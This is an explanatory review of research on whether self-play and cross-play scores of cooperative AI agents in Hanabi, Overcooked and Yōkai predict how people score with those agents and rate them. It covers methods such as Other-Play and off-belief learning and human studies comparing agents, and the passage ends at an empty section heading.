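# Do self-play and cross-play scores predict how people will receive an AI partner?

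## What the scores measure and what they are taken to predict

A cooperative AI agent is a program that works with a partner towards a shared goal, such as completing stacks of cards or cooking orders in the same kitchen. Researchers usually grade such an agent by having it play a game many times with other programs and averaging the team's points. The average is called a self-play score if the partner is a copy of the agent, and a cross-play score if the partner is an AI agent it did not train with. Many of the people who build these agents want them to work with humans, and they often treat a high score with AI partners as a sign that people will play well with the agent and like it as a partner. Only experiments with people can show how reliable that sign is, and several groups have now run them.

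Researchers rely on these scores largely because games between AI agents are faster and cheaper to run than games with people. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) released free software that runs a turn of the card game Hanabi in about a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor. At that speed, *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) could pair 128 agents in every combination and run 2,500 games per pairing, almost 41 million games in total. At about 65 turns a game, the software would need roughly three days on one processor to run them, and the agents' own calculations would add a good deal more. By comparison, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a human study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, collected fewer than 2,000 games from 241 people, who played eight each. Sessions lasted between 30 and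 90 minutes, and each participant received $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score, up to $30.

People are also hard to measure. They get tired, and Bard and colleagues noticed that players on Hanabi websites often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases any data from those sites. Players can pick up hints from a partner's eye movements or how long they take to decide. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) make the usual complaint that human evaluations are "costly and difficult-to-reproduce".

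Researchers can test an agent with human partners, but training one with them is close to impossible. One of the learning methods that Bard and colleagues tried needed 20 billion steps of play. Ross Allen, a co-author of both *Any-Play* and the 2025 human study, said in a news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that having people tell an agent what they like during training would take "millions of hours and personalities". If an AI-only score tracked human opinion, researchers could therefore use it to choose agents and also build it into the reward from which an agent learns.

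### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own hands. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for every card it places, so the maximum score is 25. In the two-player game, each person holds five cards, facing their partner. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. The game ends when the lives run out, when the stacks are complete, or when each player has taken one turn after the last card is drawn.

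Hints are too scarce to describe every card. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, and a team has 25 cards to place, each with a colour and a rank. Good players therefore infer meaning from their partner's choice of hint. If a partner points at a single red card before the red 1 has been played, the sensible guess is that the card is the red 1. Other meanings are arbitrary conventions that work only if both partners follow them. Some AI agents that learned Hanabi together used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, which no newcomer would guess.

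Scores from different Hanabi papers are not always comparable, because papers differ in how they score a team that loses its third life. The published rules give zero, and Dizdarević and colleagues follow them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) lets the team keep the points it had. A team that places 18 cards and then loses its last life scores 0 in one paper and 18 in the other. The difference matters little for two copies of a strong agent, which seldom lose all their lives, but much more for a person playing with an unfamiliar partner.

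Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup they deliver earns the team 20 points. At every step both cooks act at once, and each can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both players can see the whole kitchen. They have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way, and how hard this is depends on the floor plan. In the layout called Cramped Room, the cooks collide constantly. In Forced Coordination, neither can finish a dish alone, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Strouse, McKee and colleagues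 (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a similar game with tomatoes instead of onions and counted deliveries instead of points. Their human players had one minute per round, or 300 steps, so they had no time to puzzle over a partner's intentions as Hanabi players can.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

All the AI-only scores come from one quantity, *V(i, j)*, which is the expected final score when agent *i* plays with agent *j*. In practice, it is an average over many games. A training algorithm, α, produces different agents when run from different random starting points, or "seeds", so a score for α is an average over the agents it might produce. Lucas and Allen define the scores as follows, in slightly simpler notation.

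The self-play score pairs each agent with its own copy:

$$J_{\text{self}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\alpha}\,[V(i,i)]$$

Same-algorithm cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of α:

$$J_{\text{same}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\alpha,\;j\sim\alpha}\,[V(i,j)]$$

Between-algorithm cross-play pairs an agent from α with agents from any other algorithm β in the pool:

$$J_{\text{between}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\alpha,\;j\sim\beta,\;\beta\neq\alpha}\,[V(i,j)]$$

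A small table of invented Hanabi scores illustrates the difference. Agents A1 and A2 come from two runs of algorithm A, and B1 and B2 from two runs of algorithm B. C is a rule-based agent, whose behaviour a programmer wrote by hand. For simplicity, the score does not depend on who moves first.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 24 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| **A2** | 6 | 24 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
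| **B1** | 10 | 8 | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| **B2** | 12 | 10 | 19 | 21 | 17 |
| **C** | 5 | 3 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, are 24 for A, 21 for B and 20 for C. The same-algorithm cross-play scores, in the cells where A1 meets A2 and B1 meets B2, are 6 for A and 19 for B. C has no such score because it has only one agent. A's between-algorithm cross-play score is 8, the average of the six cells where its agents meet B1, B2 or C. The same average for B is 12. Algorithm A scores highest of the three in self-play and lowest in between-algorithm cross-play. Its two agents have each learned conventions that the other does not share.

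The between-algorithm score also depends on which other algorithms are in the pool. If we remove C from the table, the scores of A and B both become 10, although neither algorithm has changed. Lucas and Allen warn that a researcher can choose a pool that favours their preferred method, and that such scores are not comparable across pools. In practice, Off-Belief Learning, a method whose separate runs converge on nearly the same way of playing, scored 5.2 in Lucas and Allen's pool, while a closely related version scored 13.5 in the pool that Siu and colleagues assembled for the 2025 study.

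Anyone who claims that "the AI-only score" predicts something has to specify which score. Across the nine algorithms that Lucas and Allen compared, self-play and same-algorithm cross-play had a correlation of 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was −0.23 between self-play and between-algorithm cross-play, and 0.24 between the two kinds of cross-play. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but they are enough to show that the scores are not interchangeable and that no group of people's ratings could match all of them at once.

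Most papers on partners that were not trained together report same-algorithm cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the standard practice as training one implementation of one algorithm from several seeds and pairing the results. They tested whether rewriting details of the code would lower the scores. For one algorithm in one game, it made no measurable difference (4.89 points within an implementation, 4.85 across implementations). That is reassuring about the code, but all the partners in their test were still trained with the same algorithm.

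"Self-play" is also the name of a training method in which an agent improves by playing against or alongside copies of itself. An agent can have a self-play score without being trained this way. C in the table has one, and so does a program that moves at random.

### From a score to a person's opinion

The human-AI score is also a task score, achieved by one human and one agent together. Human reception is how the person judges the agent. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate the agent, asking which of two partners they prefer, or seeing whether they choose to play with the agent again.

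In the 2025 study, each participant played four games with one agent and then rated it on a seven-point scale of agreement with statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions" and "The bot is predictable". Siu and colleagues added up six of the answers, covering teamwork, mutual understanding, trust, predictability and expected future performance, and called the total the teamwork rating. After four more games with a different agent, the participant compared the two directly. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people for ratings after every game. Strouse and colleagues asked only for preferences, on a five-point scale, after every second round of cooking. In all three studies, the researchers recorded what people said about their partners but set the number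 of games in advance, so participants could not choose to play more or stop early.

An AI-only score can predict human reception through performance only if two links hold. Agents that score well with other AI agents must also score well with people (the score link), and people must think better of the agents with which they score well (the reception link). Either link can fail without the other. The score link fails when an agent's points depend on conventions that people do not know. The reception link fails if people do not want a high-scoring agent as a partner, such as a cook that delivers plenty of soup but does all the work itself and shoves past its human partner.

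Even when both links hold moderately well, AI-only scores may not predict people's ratings. Suppose that across some set of agents the AI-only score correlates at 0.6 with the human-AI score, and the human-AI score correlates at 0.6 with people's ratings. If the ratings depend on the AI-only score only through the team's performance, the correlation between AI-only scores and ratings is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Without that condition, it could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. People may dislike some habit common among high-scoring agents, which would lower the correlation. They may also respond to something that AI-only games capture and the human-AI score misses, which would raise it. Siu and colleagues reported in 2025 that some AI-only measures tracked the teamwork rating more closely than the human-AI score did. Measuring the correlation between AI-only scores and ratings directly is therefore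 useful, but it cannot show how much each link contributes. For that, a study needs all three measurements on the same agents.

### Who makes the inference

Siu and colleagues end their 2025 paper by criticizing their own field, reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). They write that researchers often assume, without any human testing, that people will prefer agents with higher self-play or cross-play scores. They cite papers by Hu and colleagues, Lucas and Allen, and Strouse and colleagues as examples. The criticism is too broad, because two of the three papers report games with people and none of them states the assumption so directly.

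Hu and colleagues call cross-play "a cheap proxy" for whether a training method has potential with human players. They argue that if agents from separate runs of one method cannot play with each other, they are unlikely to play well with agents from a different method, let alone with humans. They also describe high cross-play as "a necessary condition" for playing well with people on first meeting. A necessary condition is a reason to discard the agents that fail it, but not a reason to rank the ones that pass. This one also concerns only scores, not whether people like the agent. Hu and colleagues tested the link to scores with 20 people from a board game club, who scored higher with the new agent than with one from ordinary self-play training, but they did not ask the players which agent they preferred.

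The charge applies least to Strouse and colleagues. They did use AI partners as "a cheap proxy of performance with humans", but only to decide which agents to include in the human study. They then tested those agents with 114 people and measured both deliveries and preferences, and their new method did best on both. They also make a milder version of the same complaint, that researchers have seldom tested high-performing agents with people.

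Lucas and Allen did not test any human participants. They argue that between-algorithm cross-play predicts real-world performance better than the commonly used scores. Their laboratory's news article goes further, reporting that the researchers regard it as "the best predictor" of how an agent would do with humans. But the article also calls the connection to human preference "still a hypothesis", and Lucas and Allen end their paper by asking whether the connection exists. Allen is also an author of the 2025 study, so in the criticism he is partly correcting his own earlier hunch.

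Siu and colleagues (2021) state the whole inference most plainly. Hu and colleagues' agent had the best cross-play score of any Hanabi agent at the time and was trained to play with unfamiliar partners, so it was "reasonable to expect that humans would prefer and perform better with" it. Siu and colleagues tested this hypothesis and found that people preferred a rule-based agent.

Some researchers name cooperation with people as a goal but test their agents only with AI partners. Bard and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ultimate goal was agents able to play with other agents "or even human players", but the test they proposed used a pool of AI partners. Wolski and colleagues also start from the need for agents to coordinate with humans and other AI systems, and then, like the papers they review, measure AI pairs. This is reasonable for many of these papers because they study zero-shot coordination,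 which means cooperating with a partner one has never met or practised with. They often define it narrowly, as coordination between agents from the same algorithm. Under that definition, same-algorithm cross-play measures the goal directly and doesn't need to be validated with people. An inference is needed only when someone uses the score as evidence about people.

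## Theory and AI-only tests of whether the scores should carry over to people

The best argument for trusting cross-play scores starts from a weakness of self-play training, which rewards an agent for anything that raises the score with its own copy, including arbitrary conventions. Two robots that learn together to avoid collisions will both swerve left or both swerve right, depending on chance. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that such robots would crash half the time when they met robots from other training runs. Hu and colleagues tested 12 Hanabi agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading self-play method at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another.

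A person playing with one of these agents for the first time knows no more about its conventions than an agent from another training run does. If an agent scores well with partners it has never met, its points must come from moves that a sensible partner can work out from the rules, rather than from private conventions. People can work out those moves too, so they should score well with the agent and, because its moves make sense to them, like it better. Treutlein and colleagues describe independent training as a stand-in for the independent reasoning that people do when they have to coordinate without talking. Two training methods, Other-Play and off-belief learning, put this argument into practice.

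### The lever game and Other-Play

In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, they can do no better than guess, and their expected reward is 0.1. In another version, one lever is worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1.

| Strategy | Reward with own copy | Expected reward with a separately trained agent that uses the same strategy |
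|---|---|---|
| Settle on one of the 1-point levers | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Choose the 0.9-point lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rules don't distinguish between the nine 1-point levers, so two players who each settle on one of them match only one time in nine. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that stands out, but players trained by self-play never choose it, because it pays less than the others when both players have already agreed. Ranking the strategies by self-play score therefore ranks the one that works worse with strangers higher.

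Other-Play finds the 0.9-point lever by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers or two of the colours in Hanabi. The method looks for the strategy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where *J* is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the strategy, Φ is the set of symmetries, and φ(π²) is the partner's part after a random relabelling.

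At the start of every training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player. Each player then sees and acts in its own relabelled version of the same underlying game. Suppose two Hanabi agents start to use a red hint to mean "play your newest card". The partner may now see that hint as blue or green, which means something else to it, so the convention fails and the agents unlearn it. The relabelling doesn't change ranks, so hints about rank can still carry an agreed meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) observed in *Off-Belief Learning* that Other-Play agents do settle on rank hints to tell a partner to play a card.

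Adding Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder raised same-algorithm cross-play scores from 2.52 to 15.32. The best version, which also learned to predict whether each card was playable, reached 22.07. Self-play scores stayed near 24.

Some conventions survive the relabelling. One of the agents trained by Hu and colleagues used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That rule treats all colours alike, so swapping colours does not change it. Treutlein and colleagues used a two-round lever game to show that the method itself causes the problem, not just imperfect training. Each round, both players choose one of two levers, and they score 1 point if they match and −1 if they do not. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they do not match, they guess again. Other-Play rates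 the repeat and switch rules equally, and either earns 0.5 points on average when both players follow it. If one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round is followed by a miss in the second, and the average falls to −0.5.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning controls what an agent may infer from its partner's moves, and it does not need a list of symmetries. If a partner in Hanabi points out a green card, the rules guarantee that the card is green. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information, as opposed to information that depends on a convention, such as naming a colour only when the card is playable.

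The method trains the agent to choose each move as if all past moves had come from some fixed strategy, π₀, and all future moves will come from the strategy it is learning, π₁. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a position is

$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\,\big[V^{\pi_1}(s)\big]$$

Here *h* is everything the player has seen, and *B* gives the probability of each possible full game state, *s*, if the past moves came from π₀. The last term is the team's expected score from that state if both players use π₁ from then on. When π₀ moves at random, a green hint still proves that the card is green, but the choice to give that hint reveals nothing more.

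For Hanabi, the researchers first trained a separate model to estimate the player's hidden cards, assuming that past moves came from π₀. On each turn of the main training, the program draws a possible hand from that model, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply with that hand, and updates the agent based on the result.

A small game from the same paper shows why past and future are treated differently. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob can guess, which earns the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quit and earn 0.5. Agents from ordinary self-play training use the light as a code. Two separately trained agents have the same code half of the time and score 10, and otherwise they score −10.

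With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as a random act. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he quits for 0.5. Alice's training includes Bob's response, so the light is worth 0.5 to her, quitting is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the wall, and the pair scores 5 in every combination of training runs. If Alice's training also treated Bob's *future* moves as random, giving up 5 points to show him the animal would be a waste, and she would quit for 1 point.

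Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning leads to one strategy for any given π₀, so separate runs should agree. The training can be repeated with the finished strategy as the next π₀, so that a level 2 agent interprets hints as if they came from a sensible, literal-minded player instead of a random one. In Hanabi, the level 1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in same-algorithm cross-play, and knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. At level 4, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate with separately trained partners without arbitrary codes. Whether they will coordinate with people depends on how people play, which the proof does not cover.

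### People are a different pool of partners

The pool of AI partners behind a cross-play score may not resemble people. Suppose Hanabi players follow one of two conventions, using either rank hints or colour hints to tell a partner to play a card. Two invented agents score as follows with each kind of player:

| | Rank-hint partners | Colour-hint partners | AI pool (90% rank, 10% colour) | People (20% rank, 80% colour) |
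|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 24 | 8 | 22.4 | 11.2 |
| **Agent B** | 18 | 16 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Agent A beats agent B by 4.6 points in the AI pool but loses by 5.2 with people. Every ten percentage points of partners who switch from rank to colour hints lowers A's score relative to B's by 1.4 points. The agents tie when four in seven partners, or about 57%, use rank hints.

Let *d*ₖ be A's score minus B's with partners of type *k*, and *p*ₖ the share of partners of that type. A's average lead over B is then Σ *p*ₖ*d*ₖ. The ranking must carry over from AI partners to people if both groups contain the same types in the same proportions, or if A does better than B with every type found in either group. If A does better with some types and worse with others, the ranking carries over only if the proportions favour the same agent in both groups. A type that occurs only among people does not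 affect the AI-only score.

Real agents show the same kind of reversal. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with "Rank Bot", which relies on rank hints, and "Color Bot", which received extra reward for hinting colours early in training. Other-Play averaged 22.81 points with Rank Bot and 4.05 with Color Bot, while level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 14.46 with Rank Bot and 21.78 with Color Bot. In a mixed pool of these two bots, Other-Play has the higher average only if Rank Bot makes up more than about 68% of the pool. Rank Bot was one of the five Other-Play agents, which helps explain why the method scored so well with it.

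In the same experiments, a higher same-algorithm cross-play score did not mean better play with a program trained to copy human games. K-level reasoning, an older method in which each agent learns to play with a simpler one, scored lower than Other-Play in same-algorithm cross-play (17.17 to 21.77) but higher with the human-copying program (13.03 to 8.55). That program was the only "human" partner in the tests, so Hu and colleagues went too far in concluding that progress in zero-shot coordination carries over to play with humans.

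A low same-algorithm score does not rule out success with people either. If half of a method's training runs produce agents that use rank hints and half produce agents that use colour hints, the agents will often fail with one another, but each could still play well with people who share its convention.

People also share a set of labels, which Other-Play deliberately takes away. In the classic example, many people who lose a friend in New York City can coordinate on where to meet because some places are better known than others. In a lever game with real levers in a row, people might choose the leftmost one. If that lever pays 1 point and more people choose it than choose the 0.9-point lever, an agent would earn more by choosing it too than by following Other-Play.

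Language models learn from human text and can use such labels, but they don't use them consistently. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models a written description of the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro reliably used the light to mean "cat" and so coordinated with itself, while GPT-5.2 reasoned in one game that the natural meaning was "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall. When asked to write a complete strategy as code, many models relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

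In another of the researchers' games, where players connect hints to meanings, models that directly chose their moves matched human players' scores and used the same strategies. Hayler and colleagues regard success in their nine small games as "necessary but not sufficient" for real-world coordination. Other-Play agents would ignore the labels in all of these games, so a cross-play test among such agents could not show whether an agent can interpret the cues that people use.

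### Agents that share a training method

Same-algorithm cross-play draws on an especially narrow pool of partners because one algorithm trains them all, and that algorithm can contain its own convention. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated this with a corrected version of Other-Play, which trains several strategies, scores each with a fixed but randomly generated function, and keeps the highest scorer. Designers who use the same function then tend to choose the same strategy from among equally good ones. Cross-play scores came close to the best possible in both games they tried, and they proved the method optimal under a formal version of the zero-shot problem.

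Treutlein and colleagues then argued that the formal version must be wrong, because a random function is an arbitrary convention even if it is in the training code instead of the agent's moves. In the two-round lever game, the function might select "switch" as easily as "repeat". If it selected "switch", the resulting agents would be perfectly compatible with each other but would score −0.5 with people who repeat a choice that has just worked. They proposed that designers be allowed to agree on the general idea of an algorithm, but not on its code, settings or random seeds.

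Wolski and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters in practice. They applied Other-Play to a computer version of Yōkai, a cooperative card game in which players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in secret, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. Players can end the game early for a higher score, but they lose if the cards are not yet sorted.

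The researchers built 22 implementations of the method, varying the type of neural network, the number of layers, how the network's initial values were set, the learning-rate schedule and several other details that outside programmers might choose differently. They trained eight agents per implementation, each with a different seed, for a total of 176. They then discarded 11 implementations whose self-play scores were below 5 and paired the agents from the other 11. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94).

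This is good evidence that cross-play between seeds can stand in for cross-play between implementations of the same algorithm, at least among competent agents. Researchers can therefore avoid writing the same method several times. But the variations all came from one team, which tested one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one zero-shot method. The list of details also leaves out the choice of symmetries, which a programmer must specify for Other-Play and which can matter a great deal. In Yōkai, for example, players can swap colours or rotate the whole layout without changing the game. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, found that agents trained with both symmetries averaged 4.8 in cross-play. Agents trained only with colour swaps averaged 2.1, despite a higher self-play score. Two independent teams could easily disagree about which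 symmetries to include.

Wolski and colleagues did not test human players either, and replacing one of the agents with a person is a much bigger change than rewriting its code.

### Do the rankings hold in other games?

Recent work suggests that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the game. If the same methods ranked highest in every game, it would be more plausible that they produce some general ability to cooperate with strangers.

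In Hanabi, there is almost no gap left to close between self-play and same-algorithm cross-play scores. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary learning algorithm with a larger bonus for keeping its choices random during training. They proved that, in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy. After training, the agent always takes the action to which its policy gives the highest probability. This method scored 24.48 in two-player self-play and 24.47 in cross-play.

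However, runs can agree with each other and still play badly. As the bonus grows without limit, every run's strategy during training approaches the same one, purely random moves. Forkel and colleagues acknowledge that in some games, a bonus large enough to make the runs agree produces very poor play even after the randomness is removed.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared the leading Hanabi methods in the two-player, nine-card version of Yōkai. The maximum score is 20, and a pair that uses every hint correctly but never ends the game early gets 4.

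| Method | Self-play score | Same-algorithm cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High randomness bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning (best level in cross-play) | 4.5 | 2.8 |

In Hanabi, the high-randomness method had ranked first, off-belief learning second and Other-Play third. In Yōkai, Other-Play ranked first. Its lead over the high-randomness method is uncertain, because that method's average has a standard error of 0.8 points, but the drop for off-belief learning is clear. Part of the reason for the drop may be that hints in Yōkai can be false, so off-belief learning's belief model cannot take them at face value as it can in Hanabi. Five human participants averaged 5.7 over 25 games with each other, but they had to remember the cards they had seen, whereas the agents had a memory aid.

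Rankings can change within a single game as well. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces kitchens in which each cook sees only part of the room and may have to learn the recipe from the other. It compares four training methods on six layouts. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues developed for working with people, trains an agent with a varied population of partners. It had the lowest self-play score on every layout but the highest cross-play score on four. On the other two, where one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot, it had the lowest cross-play score. On the simpler of these, it averaged 1 point, against 112 for the best method. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between pairs, so the exact order on any one layout is less reliable than the overall pattern.

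The argument from conventions faces a different problem in the original Overcooked, where Gessler and colleagues suspected that agents failed with new partners mainly because the partners led them into unfamiliar situations. They collected positions from games between separately trained agents and started further training from those positions. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so it could not learn another agent's conventions. Average cross-play rose from 59 to 140 points on the Counter Circuit layout and from 138 to 193 on Forced Coordination, close to the self-play score of 200. The explanation is less complete for Coordination Ring, where cross-play remained 71 points below self-play.

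Agents need this kind of robustness with people too, but a high cross-play score shows only that an agent can handle the situations its AI partners create. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents scored almost as well with new AI partners (257) as with their own copies (259). Gessler and colleagues played on that layout with an older set of agents, taken from Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration, and found that leaving plates on several counters could stop the agents from working. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. This was an informal trial with different agents, so it does not directly contradict the cross-play result. But a person could easily leave plates on the counters, which AI partners that have all learned the same efficient routine might never do.

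## Head-to-head experiments in Hanabi

The most direct test of an AI-only score is to have people play with two agents and see whether they score higher with, and prefer, the one that did better with AI partners. Several groups ran such experiments in Hanabi between 2020 and 2022, and another group published one in April 2026. In the earliest, people scored higher with the agent that had the higher cross-play score. A year later, people clearly preferred an agent the researchers had expected them to like less.

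### Scores with human partners

In 2020, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. One was their best Other-Play agent, whose training discouraged arbitrary colour conventions, and the other was the leading agent trained by ordinary self-play. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, and the researchers told them nothing about the agents. Half played with the Other-Play agent first. Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so the researchers used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

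| | Self-play score | Same-algorithm cross-play | Average score with people | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play agent** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 15.75 | 45% |
| **Self-play-trained agent** | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 | 85% |

The self-play scores did not predict the difference in play with people. Cross-play ranked the agents correctly but showed a much smaller gap than play with people did. For Other-Play, the AI-only scores in the table are averages over 12 agents, and the researchers chose the agent with the best cross-play score to play with people. That agent's own cross-play score must have been above 22.07 but was almost certainly no higher than 24, so the two agents were at most about 3 points apart in cross-play. With people, the gap was 6.6 points, and the standard errors of the two averages imply a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 10 points. The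 order is much more certain than the size of the gap, because the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two (p = 0.004).

Later comparisons often use cross-play scores of 22.5 and 21.1 for the two methods, which are averages after Hu and colleagues dropped the worst agent from each group of 12. With every agent included, the averages are 22.07 and 17.65. Most of that 4.4-point gap comes from a single poor agent that the club members never played with, so the wider gap only appears to forecast the human result better. The self-play-trained agent they did play with scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seeds. Unlike the club members, those partners had learned similar habits from the same training.

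If losing the last life had cost a team all its points, as in the published rules, the self-play-trained agent would have kept its points in only three of its 20 games. Its average could then have been at most 3.75, and Other-Play would still have come first.

Self-play scores were no better at predicting results with people in a 2021 competition at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Kantack (2021) describes the winning agent, Cyclone, in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*. Twenty-one people played two games with each of seven agents, which the organizers disguised with names such as "Agent A". Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with them, about 4 more than an agent based on off-belief learning, although its self-play score was only 20.1. It also outscored Fireflower, a rule-based agent for which Siu and colleagues list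 a published self-play score of 22.7.

Kantack had recorded 376 of their own decisions in Hanabi, tuned one version of Cyclone to imitate them, and then tuned the competition version to score well with that imitation. A third version, tuned for self-play, scored 20.6 with a copy of itself, so anyone choosing by self-play score would have picked it over the competition version, which won. Kantack also calls 16.5 a record for play with humans, ahead of Other-Play's 15.8, but the two averages come from different groups of people, and a difference of 0.7 points means little.

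Like Hu and colleagues, Kantack reports only scores, so both experiments test the score link alone.

### Other-Play and SmartBot

In 2021, Siu and colleagues also collected people's opinions of their AI partners. They compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the rule-based agent with the highest self-play score at the time. SmartBot tracks what each player can know about each card, so it can play a card it has identified as safe even when its partner does not realize this, which saves the team a hint. Bard and colleagues explain that this reasoning assumes the partner follows SmartBot's rules. If the partner does not, SmartBot's calculations can rule out every possible identity for a card it holds.

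That sounds like a poor partner for a stranger, and the researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and like it better. They found no published cross-play score for SmartBot, so the only AI-only scores they had for both agents were from self-play (24.1 for Other-Play and 23.0 for SmartBot). Co-author Ross Allen explained the expected preference in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory news article: "generally we'll like something better if we do well."

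Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. About half started with each agent. The participants did not know which agent was which, although the researchers did. After every game, they rated 12 statements about themselves, the agent and the team on a seven-point scale. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing their first partner with their second. Sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

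The researchers detected no difference in score between the agents (p = 0.709), but this does not prove that the agents were equally good. People played only 87 games with each agent, and individual results varied widely. One person's three-game totals with the two agents differed by 57 points out of a possible 75. Scores also rose from the first set of games to the second, probably because people were learning as they played.

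The final comparison was much clearer. On average, participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and found it more reliable. They also judged it the better Hanabi player, although the scores did not show this. Only the question about mental effort had no clear winner. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after Other-Play ignored several hints.

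Some of the people who did best with Other-Play still preferred SmartBot. Siu and colleagues picked out four:

| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 57 | 28 | Strongest possible |
| **19** | 68 | 48 | Strongest possible |
| **20** | 70 | 35 | Strongest possible |
| **2** | 68 | 54 | One step below the strongest |

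The first three had each scored 24 in at least one game with Other-Play, and participant 2 had the highest combined total in the study. These four cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this was, but they show that a person can score twice as much with one agent and still firmly prefer the other. Across all the games, people agreed slightly more that the team was playing well when the score was higher (a correlation of 0.28). Their ratings of how well the agent itself was playing had no detectable correlation with the score.

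The news article also claims that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent, but the published paper makes no such claim. Siu and colleagues report that the average answer differed significantly from neutral, which is possible even if several people preferred Other-Play or had no preference. They also found that the less experienced players gave the two agents similar ratings after each game, which would be odd if they all had a clear favourite.

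### The effect of experience

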